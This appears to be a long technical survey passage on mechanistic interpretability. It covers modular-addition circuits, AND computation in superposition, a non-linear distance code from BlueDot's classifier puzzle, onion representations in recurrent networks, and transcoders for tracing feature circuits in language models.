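A network trained with ReLUs to do modular addition can still work with some other activation functions, but they must have an even part, meaning a component that takes the same value at z and −z. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention to add modulo 23, then swapped the ReLU for other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |z|, z², z⁴ and the exponential function. It fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with z or z³, which have no even part.

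That partly rehabilitates the guess about squares. In a network that averages its inputs, no neuron can read a difference such as cos α − cos β, so the original version can't be right there. But squares of *sums* also work:

(cos α + cos β)² − (sin α + sin β)² = 4·cos²((α − β)/2)·cos(α + β)

For 9 and 5, the left side is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, the cosine of 60°. So the descriptions "subtracts squares" and "approximates an integral" are more similar than they sound. The second also covers how the neurons divide the work among their phases.

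He and colleagues also worked out what the whole population of neurons computes in an idealised version with squares, in which every frequency is equally common and the phases balance. For 9 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer, 14, gets a score proportional to 10.5. Two wrong answers, 18 (9 + 9) and 10 (5 + 5), get 4.75 each, and all the others get −1. These false peaks do no harm once the weights are large enough, because turning the scores into probabilities exaggerates the differences. But someone who knew only that the layer "adds" could not predict which mistakes a weakened version of the network would make.

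The phases don't need to be evenly spaced. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with random phases give the right sum with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that a single neuron trained on the task doesn't always converge to one frequency. However, *Assign and Add* (2026) found the pattern in a model trained on compositional arithmetic, where the inputs to one second-layer neuron almost perfectly matched the predicted wave.

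Researchers have also questioned whether "clock" and "pizza" are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm underlies circuits that had looked unrelated, partly because some networks use far more frequencies than others. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied all the neurons behind each learned representation as a single object. They compared hundreds of circuits and concluded that networks with fixed and learned attention implement the same algorithm. If they are right, some of the earlier disagreement came from looking at neurons one at a time.

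### Thousands of ANDs from a thousand neurons

The XOR circuit used one neuron for one AND. At that rate, computing the AND of every pair among 100 features would take 4,950 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* studies how a layer could compute all these ANDs with fewer neurons if only a few features are active at once, and calls this the Universal-AND problem.

Newgas trained a small model to compute the AND of every pair of its 100 inputs, three of which are active at a time. The model has 1,000 ReLU neurons, and a final layer computes each of the 4,950 ANDs as a weighted sum of their outputs. The inputs are not in superposition, so only neurons are scarce. Newgas calls this compressed computation and reserves the term *computation in superposition* for networks that work directly on superposed features.

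After training, each neuron's input weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the others, in no apparent order. For any two inputs a and b, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. The class Newgas calls A has the positive weight for both inputs, and C has the negative weight for both. B1 has the positive weight for a and the negative one for b, while B2 has the reverse. By the proportions above, about 56% of neurons belong to A, 19% each to B1 and B2, and 6% to C. Suppose each neuron also adds a constant of 0.05 and no other input is active. The table gives each class's output, and the last row adds up the outputs after multiplying them by the readout weights:

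| Class | Readout weight | Neither active | Only a | Only b | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | −4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | −4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | +4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The AND appears only when the readout subtracts the B classes, since none of the four classes computes it alone. Neurons in class A are active whatever the two inputs are. Each neuron belongs to one of these classes for every pair of inputs, so every neuron helps to compute all 4,950 ANDs. Training didn't produce separate circuits even when Newgas supplied enough neurons to give each pair its own.

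The table leaves out the third active input, which adds 0.1 to some neurons and −0.25 to others. The readout reduces this noise by averaging over many neurons in each class. Newgas estimates that the variance of the remaining error is proportional to s²/d, for s active inputs and d neurons. Four times as many neurons would halve the typical error, and twice as many active inputs would double it. The estimate relies on approximations that Newgas has not proved.

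The original paper on the problem proposed a sparser design, in which each neuron is connected to only a few of the m inputs. By Newgas's estimate, the dense circuit is more accurate as long as s grows more slowly than √d/log²m. This estimate applies to very large networks. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the formula for the sparse design (using natural logarithms) would connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs.

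### Shared codes

Neurons are arranged differently when a network has to compute only certain ANDs. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output to detect whether both inputs were active in at least one of eight particular pairs.

In the feature channel coding account, each AND has a code, a set of neurons that read both of its inputs, a and b, with positive weights. Every neuron in the code computes roughly ReLU(a + b − constant), and the output sums these values. In one trained network, the code for inputs 3 and 11 had six neurons. The codes overlap, and one neuron responded to four of the eight input pairs.

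Overlap can cause false positives. Inputs 3 and 4 were not a pair in this task, but they shared two neurons, so activating both produced some evidence for a pair. The network counteracted this with neurons that lower the output. One of them had positive weights for both 3 and 4, so it cancelled the false positive. Its weights for the true pair, 3 and 11, had opposite signs and mostly cancelled, so it had little effect on the correct signal. Newgas's B1 and B2 neurons similarly have weights of opposite sign for the two inputs and lower the AND output.

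Adler and colleagues found unusually direct evidence for these codes in the first layer's weights. They ignored the weights' signs and matched each input with the one whose weights were most similar. For networks with enough training data to do the task well, this nearly always recovered all the pairs. The method required knowing that the inputs came in pairs, but not running the network or training a replacement for its layer.

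In a harder test, each AND had four inputs, and the networks had 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Errors began to build up when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. Adler and colleagues attribute this to a lack of room for more codes. If the networks rely only on these codes, neurons that raise the output should have a negative constant, so that a single active input isn't enough to trigger them. But this became less common at around 15 to 20 ANDs, whatever the size of the network. The two larger networks were still accurate at that point, so they were probably relying partly on something else.

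The arrangement a network learns can depend on how training penalises errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reviews a dispute over networks with 50 neurons that had to compute the ReLU of 100 features. One group argued that ordinary training, which penalises squared errors, mostly led the network to exploit a quirk of the task. Another found that penalising the fourth power of the errors, which gives large errors more weight, produced computation in superposition. According to *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), the resulting network assigns each feature a sparse code of neurons, much like the design that Newgas's dense circuit failed to match. The resemblance is only suggestive, because that design was for yes/no features and this network works with continuous values.

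### Errors over several steps

A small error in one AND may not matter until another step uses the result. Suppose each reading can be off by 0.1. An AND neuron adds two readings, so its output can be off by 0.2. In the worst case, the error grows to 0.4 after a second step and 0.8 after a third, which is too large to tell 0 from 1. Each step also adds new interference, which this calculation leaves out.

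The standard remedy is to clean up between steps. For a yes/no feature with reading z, two neurons can compute

2·ReLU(z − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(z − 0.75)

which is exactly 0 for readings up to 0.25 and exactly 1 for readings of at least 0.75. Cleaning up after the first AND would turn an error of 0.2 into no error at all. But a network with more features than neurons can't spare two neurons for each feature, so the clean-up also has to happen in superposition, and it only works while the errors are small enough.

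The 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes two theoretical solutions. In the paper that posed the Universal-AND problem, computing layers alternate with ReLU layers that correct errors. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit instead sort inputs by how many outputs each one affects, which lets them build layers that can follow one another.

The survey also gives a number of neurons that is enough to compute all pairwise ANDs in one layer when the number of active features is fixed. This number grows roughly with the square root of the number of features if the inputs are in superposition, and with the eighth power of the logarithm if each input has its own dimension. For a million features, the eighth power of the natural logarithm is about 1.3 billion, which is far below the 500 billion possible pairs but of little use for judging layers of realistic size. *The Ball and the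 Box* (2026) replaces growth rates like these with sharp thresholds for how many pairwise ANDs a layer can support.

Computing features takes much more capacity than storing them. Newgas cites Adler and Shavit's result that the number of neurons needed to compute m pairwise ANDs grows roughly as √m·log m, while storing m features can take a number of dimensions proportional to log m. An MLP layer may therefore have too few neurons even when the residual stream has ample room for its features.

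It is mostly unknown whether trained networks correct their errors in this way. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* mentions one set of experiments that disturbed the activations of large language models and found evidence of error correction for particular features. Most of the small networks that researchers fully understand have only one layer of neurons, so studying them can't answer the question.

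### When "AND" is the wrong name

The label "AND" summarises the 100,000 input weights of Newgas's layer in one word. It describes the readout well when three inputs are active, but it describes the neurons less accurately, because the same outputs also give XOR when B1 and B2 are weighted by 20/3 and C by −40/3. Newgas suggests that this could be why probes can read XORs that don't seem useful to a language model. It would also explain why probes for single features often still generalise, since reading XOR takes larger weights and training usually favours small ones.

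The neurons may not need to learn anything. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern of readout weights appeared, and the learned two-value weights reduced the error only by a constant factor. A probe could find an AND in almost any layer of random neurons, so finding one doesn't show that the layer learned to compute it.

A network can also appear to compute an AND when it computes only a weighted sum of the inputs. With ten or more active inputs out of 100, and especially with few neurons, training sometimes settled on an output of about 0.4·(a + b). This is 0 when neither input is active, 0.4 when one is, and 0.8 when both are, so a threshold of 0.5 would make it look like a perfect AND. But a later neuron could compute the same sum directly from a and b, so the output provides nothing new. The two-step circuit computes XOR by taking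 one more weighted sum with a real AND, which wouldn't work with this output. Setting both inputs to 0.5 would reveal the difference, because the weighted sum gives 0.4 and ReLU(a + b − 1) gives 0.

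## Small networks that do store a feature non-linearly

Othello-GPT appeared to store the board non-linearly until researchers probed for "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". For two kinds of small network, researchers tried linear explanations first and found that they failed. One is a text classifier that uses a distance, instead of a direction, to record whether a text mentions a country. The others are recurrent networks that record the order of a list in the lengths of vectors. These networks are a good test of whether a step-by-step account still helps when a feature is stored non-linearly.

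### A feature that vanishes for one layer

The classifier comes from *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety. MiniLM, an existing sentence encoder, turns a short text into 384 numbers. A five-layer network of ReLU neurons then uses those numbers to predict eight yes/no features. Six are whether the text mentions a number, colour, food, country, person or body part, and the other two are its sentiment and whether it is a question. The network gets each feature right more than 95% of the time.

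The puzzle concerns the 64 outputs of the second hidden layer. BlueDot told entrants that seven of the features each had a direction there and one did not. Entrants had to identify the exception and explain how the network stored it.

One entrant trained a linear and a non-linear probe for each feature and scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Both probes scored at least 0.995 on seven of the features. On "country", the linear probe scored 0.487 and the non-linear one 0.987. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle*, a write-up by other entrants, reports that a linear probe read "country" with 99% accuracy in the first hidden layer, 43% in the second and 96% in the third.

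After Othello-GPT, one possibility is that "country" is a combination of simpler features that the layer does store linearly. The entrant with the AUC scores found no such combination among the features the network was supposed to predict. They tried the AND, OR and XOR of every pair of the other seven labels, and the best of these 63 combinations agreed with "country" on 51.2% of the texts, which is about chance level.

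### A band or a bullseye?

The same entrant then gave a probe the squares and products of the positions along the main directions of variation, and the probe's AUC rose to 0.973. One axis carried more than three times as much weight as any other, and it nearly coincided with the direction for "food" (a cosine similarity of 0.87). The sign of a text's position on this axis shows whether it mentions food, and the distance from zero shows whether it mentions a country, with country texts closer to zero. The squared position alone predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976.

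With made-up round numbers, the arrangement looks like this:

| Food | Country | Position on the food axis | Distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −2 | 2 |
| no | yes | −1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 2 | 2 |

The two country positions lie between the other two, so no single threshold separates them from the others. But one threshold is enough if we already know whether the text mentions food. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* therefore undid the code by multiplying the position by the sign of "food", which turns the four values into 2, 1, 1 and 2. In the real network, this raised a linear probe's accuracy from 43% to 93%. The write-up therefore calls the code an XOR with food. The XOR is in the position, because mentioning a country moves a food text to the left and a non-food text to the right. This is consistent with the failed search for XORs, which compared the labels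 themselves.

Another entrant described a plane instead of a line, using a probe that first compressed the 64 numbers into a few. With two numbers, it identified country texts with 97.3% accuracy, matching a probe that used all 64. In the resulting plane, country texts form four small clusters around the centre, and the other texts lie further out. The direction from the centre gives food and sentiment with about 98% accuracy, but only the distance indicates whether a text is a country text.

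The line may be an edge-on view of the plane. Seen from the side, a dartboard's bullseye becomes a short segment in the middle of a line. A probe restricted to one number reached 94.7%, so most of the outer texts must lie well to either side of that segment. If they formed an even ring with twice the bullseye's radius, a third of them would appear to fall inside it. Their position on either side fits the finding that food splits the plane into left and right.

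To see which description is closer to what the network uses, the second entrant measured how the network's "country" output responds to small changes in the 64 numbers. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in these responses. The plane they span overlapped substantially with the probe's plane, scoring 0.757, where identical planes score 1 and random ones about 0.18. This favours the plane, though the line is a good approximation.

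### Moving texts in and out

The second entrant also edited the activations, changing each text's distance from the centre but not its direction or the other 62 dimensions. Moving non-country texts inward flipped the network's "country" prediction in 82.1% of cases, and moving country texts outward flipped it in 99.2%. The other seven predictions each changed in about 1% of cases or fewer.

These edits are better evidence than a swap test with a flexible non-linear map, which can succeed even on an untrained network. The entrant fixed the plane beforehand and changed only one easily stated quantity. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* used a learned search to find a single non-linear coordinate that flipped the output when swapped between texts. That result agrees with the edits but would be less convincing by itself.

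The entrant also replaced every text's position in the plane with the average position. Accuracy on "country" fell to 50.1%, so the network had no other usable copy of that feature at this layer. Accuracy on the other features fell by at most about two percentage points, so food and sentiment, though clearly visible in the plane, must also have copies outside it.

### From a direction to a distance and back

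The description of the code so far is fairly complete, but it leaves out how a feature that was linear one layer earlier came to be stored this way, and how the next layer recovers it.

Just before the second layer's ReLU, a linear probe can still detect "country" from the neurons' values. Nearly all of this linear signal is in 53 neurons whose values are negative for almost every text. A linear probe on these neurons alone reached 98.1%, while one on the other 11 reached 47.6%. Because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, it removes nearly all of the linear signal.

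The distance code already exists before the ReLU, where classifying texts by their distance from the centre gives 93.1% accuracy, compared with 94.8% afterwards. The values before the ReLU are weighted sums of the first layer's outputs, so the first layer must already hold the feature both as a distance and as a direction that the network then loses.

The third layer rebuilds the "country" feature. The 16 neurons that matter most for it all work in roughly the same way. Each outputs zero on one side of a straight line across the plane, and on the other side its output grows with distance from the line. The outputs increase outward in different directions, and their sum approximates the distance from the centre.

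A simplified version shows why this works. Let a point lie at distance r and angle θ, and let n neurons face evenly spaced directions φ₁ to φₙ, with all their lines passing through the centre. Their outputs add up to

Σ ReLU(r · cos(θ − φᵢ)) ≈ n·r/π

About half the neurons are active for any given point. As the point moves around the centre, some switch off and others switch on, so the total stays nearly the same. It doubles when r doubles. The approximation improves quickly with the number of neurons:

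| Neurons | Smallest sum at r = 1 | Largest sum at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 2.41 | 2.61 |
| 16 | 5.03 | 5.13 |

With eight neurons, the sum is at most 2.61 for points at distance 1 and at least 4.83 for points at distance 2. A later neuron can separate the two groups by whether the sum is below a threshold such as 3.7, and "country" is then a linear feature again.

The networks that added numbers on a clock face used a similar layer of ReLU neurons pointing in different directions. Their output weights varied with each neuron's direction, so the output depended on twice the angle. With equal output weights, the angle cancels and the distance remains. The same kind of layer can therefore extract a point's angle or its distance, depending on the output weights.

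The fan also favours the plane over the line. Reading a distance along a line takes only two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so the others would have no reason to point in so many directions. But the real fan is uneven. Where more neurons point the same way, the sum rises faster and the boundary of the "country" region moves closer to the centre, which makes the region an ellipse. If the ellipse is narrowest along the food axis, it would look much like a band, which may be why the one-line description works so well.

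### How much the puzzle can show

BlueDot presented its network as an exception to how most networks represent features. It shows that a network can store a feature as a distance and use it, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training leads to this. Eight features fit easily into 64 dimensions at right angles to each other, so one entrant's suggestion that the network reused the food axis to save room is unlikely to be right.

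The unusual layers also aren't part of a transformer, although MiniLM is one. They have no residual stream, so any information the ReLU removes is lost. In a transformer, a linear copy of "country" in the stream would bypass the neurons, and a later layer could still read it. A layer could remove that copy only by writing its opposite to the stream. Someone looking only at the neurons' outputs might find a distance code even though the model also had a direction for the same feature.

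The code breaks the definition of linearity that matters most to Olah. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah explained that when a feature has several dimensions, a change in meaning has to be a change in angle, because moving away from the origin should only make the same thing stronger. In the puzzle's plane, moving away from the origin changes the answer from "country" to "no country".

### A list stored in layers

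A recurrent network keeps a single state vector, which it updates after reading each token. To repeat a list, it has to store the whole list in that vector. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studies how networks do this.

They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update each component of the state by the rule

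new value = (1 − z) · old value + z · candidate

The gate z lies between 0 and 1. When it is near 1, new information replaces the component's old value, and when it is near 0, the component barely changes. The networks read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a start signal, and had to repeat the tokens in order. At each output step, they received their previous output as input. Networks with 48 to 1,024 state dimensions repeated at least 95% of new lists without a mistake.

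The natural linear solution would store the token at each list position in its own subspace, a separate group of directions. The gates in the largest networks seem to do this by closing sharply on different groups of components at different times, which preserves what each group holds. In a network with 64 dimensions, all the gates close gradually and together, so each new token enters the state more weakly than the one before.

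Csordás and colleagues proposed that the small networks store a token's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. They call this an onion representation and built a toy version of it, in which each token's vector is 0.4 times as long as the previous one. If a and b are the vectors for two tokens, the list "a, b, a" becomes

1·a + 0.4·b + 0.16·a = 1.16·a + 0.4·b

To repeat the list, the network outputs the token with the largest component, subtracts that token at the appropriate scale, and does the same again:

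| Step | Component of a | Component of b | Output | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.4 | a | 1·a |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.4 | b | 0.4·b |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0 | a | 0.16·a |

The network can do the subtraction because it receives each output as its next input, which identifies the token to subtract. The factor must be below 0.5 so that the later tokens together can't outweigh the first. With 0.4, they add up to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.67, compared with 1 for the first token. All five trained copies of the toy model repeated every test list correctly.

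No weighted sum can detect whether the *second* token is a. Any weighted sum that rises when a comes second rises two and a half times as much when a comes first, because the two vectors differ only in length. The state is still a sum of feature vectors, one for each token at each position, so it meets Garg and colleagues' condition for linear storage but not their condition for linear access. The onion also fails Olah's test that scaling represents intensity, since lengthening the vector for "a in second place" turns it into the vector for "a in first place".

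### Which networks used it

Csordás and colleagues tested the linear explanations by using a learned rotation to run swap tests between lists, with each rotated dimension assigned to at most one position. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, because a network that stored pairs could use the token it had just output to look up the next one.

For the onion explanation, they learned one vector per token and a scale for each position. To replace a token, they subtracted its vector from the state and added the new token's vector, both multiplied by that position's scale. The percentages below are averages over five networks of each size.

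| State dimensions | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists repeated correctly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Swaps, one subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swaps, one subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edits | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The linear accounts fail completely for the two smallest sizes and work very well for the largest. At 128 dimensions, the pair account works about half the time, so networks of this size probably don't fit either description neatly.

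The onion edits succeed at every size, so their success alone can't show that a network uses an onion. Csordás and colleagues think the edits work on large networks because the gates there also close in order, so a separate scale for each component can imitate the gates. The case that small networks use onions depends on the contrast with the linear swaps and on a control, where removing the exponential change of scale reduced the edits' success rate from 87% to 21% at 64 dimensions.

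The onion edit has about as many parameters as a rotation of the same space, so greater flexibility probably doesn't explain its success. At 64 dimensions, the edit uses 34 learned vectors, or 2,176 numbers, while a rotation has 2,016 free parameters, before counting the assignment of dimensions to positions. A specific non-linear hypothesis can therefore be about as restrictive as a general linear one, which partly resolves the dilemma that Sutter and colleagues described.

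On the 64-dimensional networks, a linear probe recovered 1% of the lists, and an ordinary non-linear probe that read the whole list at once recovered 4%. A probe that decoded and removed one token at a time recovered 97%. The usual comparison between a linear and a non-linear probe would have missed the code, and might have suggested that the networks hadn't stored the list.

### Lack of space is only part of the reason

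Csordás and colleagues explain the onion representation by the fact that it needs fewer directions. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, and giving each its own direction at right angles to the rest would take far more than 64 dimensions, whereas an onion needs only 30 directions.

Their control experiment complicates this explanation. They trained GRUs of the same sizes that did not receive their previous outputs as input. At 64 dimensions, these networks repeated the lists perfectly, and swapping the subspaces for pairs worked 95% of the time, so there was enough room for a linear solution. The onion solution was not available to these networks, because an onion is hard to peel without feedback from previous outputs. At 48 dimensions, networks without the feedback did noticeably worse at the task, which suggests that space does matter at that size.

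The control also shows that the linear swaps can work on networks this small, so their failure on the original 64-dimensional networks is unlikely to be caused by the method.

Onion representations seem to appear when a network is both short of space and going to read its memory in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that an onion works well for repeating a list forwards or backwards, but not for looking up an arbitrary item. To find the fifth token, the network would first have to remove the other four.

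### Recurrent networks on other tasks, and transformers

Work on related tasks supports the idea that reading order matters. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) studied networks that had to output a list repeatedly. A linear change of coordinates separated the stored items at every time step. An onion representation would suit this task badly, because peeling it destroys the list, which the network needs for the next repetition.

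*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes 2026 experiments by Sharma and others on networks that must output each feature after a set delay, so the state has to hold both the feature and its age. In the linear versions, the same weights multiply the state at every step. If these weights rotate a feature's vector as well as scale it, features of different ages point in different directions, and a weighted sum can pick out one age with some interference from the others. In an onion, the vectors for all ages are parallel, so this interference is at its maximum. With only two dimensions and too many features, the networks tended either to keep a feature for every delay they needed or to drop it entirely.

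Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, although they suspect that onions could occur there. They argue that a large language model has to fit an enormous number of features into a fairly small residual stream, so the pressure to compress may be as strong as in a tiny GRU. Normalisation would not rule out an onion, since rescaling the whole vector leaves the ratios between the onion's layers intact. But a transformer has much less need for one, because attention can fetch an earlier token from its own position, so the model doesn't have to store a whole list in one vector. A transformer would also need several layers of neurons, or several output steps, to decode an onion token by token.

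The later evidence on transformers is indirect. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) suggests that the length of an activation vector carries some information about how deeply a word is nested in the sentence's grammar, and affects how strongly later layers process the vector. This is a working hypothesis for one common type of normalisation. Even if the hypothesis is right, one length for the whole vector is much simpler than a separate length for each stored token.

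In 2025, Walker and others reported features in an image model and GPT-2 Large that depend on closeness to a central point. Of the counterexamples Lee and colleagues list, this is the most similar to BlueDot's distance code, so distance codes may not be confined to puzzles. Still, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that *required* a non-linear code.

### What the steps add to the code

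Reading or editing "country" in the puzzle's second layer requires the distance rule because, unlike Othello-GPT, that layer has no simpler linear features to use instead. One could treat the plane's two coordinates as linear features that the next layer combines, as Elhage and colleagues suggest. This circuit is correct, but neither coordinate means "country" or part of it, so the reader still has to learn that country texts lie near the centre.

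The circuit is useful for predicting what the network will do. If we knew only that the code is a distance, we would expect a circular boundary. The uneven fan of neurons explains why the boundary is an ellipse. It also implies that silencing the neurons that face one way should make the network misclassify texts far out on that side as country texts, while texts on the opposite side should be unaffected.

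It's hard to describe the onion code without describing the steps that read it. The length 0.4 means "second" only because the network will subtract the first token before it reads the next one. Each step is ordinary. When the network is about to output a token, that token has the largest component, and the output layer finds it with one weighted sum per possible token. The network can therefore always read the current token linearly, though not the later ones. We would expect this from the access argument, which gives no reason to make a feature readable before anything has to read it.

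From these steps, we can also predict that a small early mistake will show up late in the list, which we couldn't predict from a table of which vector stands for which list. Suppose the toy model's first subtraction is slightly off and leaves 10% of the first token behind. The second and third tokens, with lengths of 0.4 and 0.16, are still larger than this remainder, so the network outputs them correctly. The fourth has a length of only 0.064, so the network outputs the first token again instead.

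Standard tools can miss part of what these networks store. A sparse autoencoder trained on an onion representation would probably find the 30 token directions, and its features would look sensible. But a researcher who treated each feature as simply present or absent, or interpreted its strength as the network's confidence, would miss the order of the list.

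## Replacing neuron layers in language models with sparse linear features

In Othello-GPT and the addition networks, researchers knew roughly which quantities the network needed, such as the owner of a square or the angle of a number, but nobody has a comparable list for a language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can provide candidates by splitting activation vectors into linear features, but it only identifies the features at one point in the network. A circuit also includes the connections between those features and the features at the next point.

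### Why SAE features don't connect into circuits

Suppose one SAE describes the residual stream before an MLP layer and another describes the layer's output. A feature in the first SAE can affect a feature in the second through that layer only by way of the layer's neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature is typically a dense combination of many neurons, each with its own non-linearity.

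The AND neuron from the XOR circuit, ReLU(a + b − 1), is a small example of the problem. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the neuron's output by 0.1 if b is 1 but has no effect if b is 0, so no single weight describes how strongly a affects the output. This is manageable for one neuron, but a feature that depends on thousands of neurons can have a different effective weight for every combination of active and inactive neurons.

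Researchers can still measure a connection on one input, or approximate it by holding each neuron's degree of activation fixed, as He and colleagues did in Othello. Dunefsky and colleagues explain that such measurements don't show how the connection behaves on other inputs. If an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a later feature, we still don't know whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature sometimes fails to. Averaging over many sentences gives a more general answer but doesn't show what happened in any particular sentence.

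### How a transcoder works

A transcoder is a stand-in for the whole MLP layer. It is much wider than the layer it replaces, but only a few of its units are active on any input. If x is the layer's input, the transcoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature. Feature i has an input direction eᵢ, which is a row of W_enc, and an output direction dᵢ, which is a column of W_dec. The formula has the same form as the one for an ordinary MLP layer. The difference comes from the training loss:

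‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in predicting the real layer's output, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most features to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two. An SAE can use the same formulas, but it is trained to reproduce its own input, whereas a transcoder is trained to predict the layer's output from the layer's input.

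The weight between two features is now easy to calculate. An earlier feature i adds fᵢ·dᵢ to the residual stream, and a later feature j starts by taking the dot product of the stream with eⱼ. Feature i therefore contributes

fᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the input of feature j. The strength fᵢ depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the trained weights. If an attention head carries the feature over from another token, the head's weights first transform dᵢ, and the amount of attention scales the result.

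In an example with made-up numbers, the residual stream has three dimensions, and a later feature, "say Austin", has input direction (0.5, 0.5, 0) and constant −1.5.

| Earlier feature | Output direction | Weight to "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| capital | (0, 2, −1) | 1 |
| California | (−1, 0, 2) | −0.5 |

If "Texas" has strength 1.2 and "capital" has strength 0.9, "say Austin" receives 1.2 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 0.6 and becomes active. With the same weights, it receives −0.3 from "Texas" alone and stays at zero. It also stays at zero with "California" at 1.2 and "capital" at 0.9, when it receives −0.6 + 0.9 − 1.5 = −1.2.

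### Why this ReLU is acceptable and the neurons' is not

The transcoder in this example is just as non-linear as the AND neuron. Making "Texas" slightly stronger has an effect only when "capital" is active. A neuron's input is also a weighted sum with fixed weights. So it isn't obvious what we gain by replacing the neurons with a transcoder.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that the sparsity of a transcoder makes its units interpretable, so each ReLU belongs to something a person can name. A reader who knows that "Texas" and "capital" both feed "say Austin" can apply that knowledge to another sentence. If the main contributor to a feature is active again, the feature will probably be active too, unless some other feature suppresses it. With polysemantic neurons, the reader would have to track the states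 of thousands of units with no clear meaning and add up their outputs to get anything meaningful.

This justification depends entirely on whether the features are interpretable and match what the layer does. The transcoder's ReLU is not special, so if a model's neurons were already interpretable, the same analysis would work on them directly.

### The first comparisons, and "greater than"

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoders are worse than SAEs. They took 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, shuffled them, and judged whether each had a clear pattern in the examples that activated it most strongly. They found a clear pattern for 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. They also replaced MLP layers in three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. For a given number of active features, transcoders damaged the models' predictions no more than SAEs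 did, and often less. They had tuned the learning rate on transcoders, which may have slightly favored transcoders.

They then tested whether they could work out what a feature means without reading any text that activates it. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, they traced the contributions back to features in the first layer. They could see which tokens each first-layer feature responds to by multiplying its input direction with every token's embedding. The contributions came from a semicolon at the current position and from a year, a surname and an opening bracket before it. From this, they guessed that the feature detects semicolons in academic citations. The text that activated it most strongly did include citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

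The largest case study by Dunefsky and colleagues used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. Michael Hanna and others had already traced this behaviour to particular layers and examined neurons in the MLP of layer 10. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced that MLP with a transcoder and ran all 100 such prompts. They ranked features and neurons by how much their activations varied, and kept only the top few of each.

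With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than the neurons did. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while many more neurons were needed to do the same. The features also suggest a simple algorithm, in which each feature responds to starting years in a certain range and raises the scores of later years. The weights were consistent with this, since the strongest connections into these features, through the attention head that carries the starting year, came from features for two-digit numbers.

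Adding the 24th feature, which raised all years about equally, sharply reduced performance, and even the full transcoder did not recover all of the original model's performance. The short description therefore approximates the layer well but omits part of what it does. Ranking by variance may also have put the neurons at a disadvantage, because a neuron that varies a lot doesn't necessarily matter for this task.

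### From a stack of layers to a graph for one prompt

Using a separate transcoder for each layer often produces long chains of near-identical features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and found a path of seven consecutive features that all represented Copenhagen. They developed an alternative at Anthropic, the cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature still reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate output direction for that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer 5, for example, is the sum of contributions from active features in layers 1 to 5. With this design, the chain of Copenhagen features shrinks to features in layer 1.

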